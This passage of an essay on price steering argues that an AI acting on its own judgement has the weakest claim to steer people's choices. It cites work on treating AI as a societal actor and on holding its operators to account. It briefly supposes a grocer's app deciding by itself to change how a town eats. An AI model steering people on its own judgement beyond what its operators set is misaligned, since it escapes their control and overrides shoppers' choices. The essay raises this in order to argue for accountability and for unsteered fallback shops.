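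A seller can change his policy faster than a state can, but customers can force him to only if they can buy elsewhere. If he adds a surcharge for a shopper's own good, he seems to need her specific consent and to need to offer the ordinary price to anyone who refuses. Otherwise he is deciding how she should live, with only his own opinion to authorise it.

The AI acting on its own judgement has the weakest claim to authorise steering. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. The term describes what these systems do, without implying that they are persons. Treating AI this way could help regulators notice power that no person is consciously using, but it could also give companies something else to blame. Lazar agrees that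 an AI can exercise power when its designers could not foresee or control its decisions. He adds that this does not make it morally responsible, and that existing systems also remain tools of the people behind them. If a grocer's app decides by itself to change how a town eats, the town should still be able to hold the grocer to account for installing it and leaving it on.

The system becomes harder to reverse, whoever runs it, once every shop relies on it and nobody remembers how to set prices without it. A town could require at least one grocer in each district to charge everyone the same prices. Shoppers who disliked the steering could shop there, auditors could compare those prices with the steered ones, and the town would still have working shops if it switched the system off.
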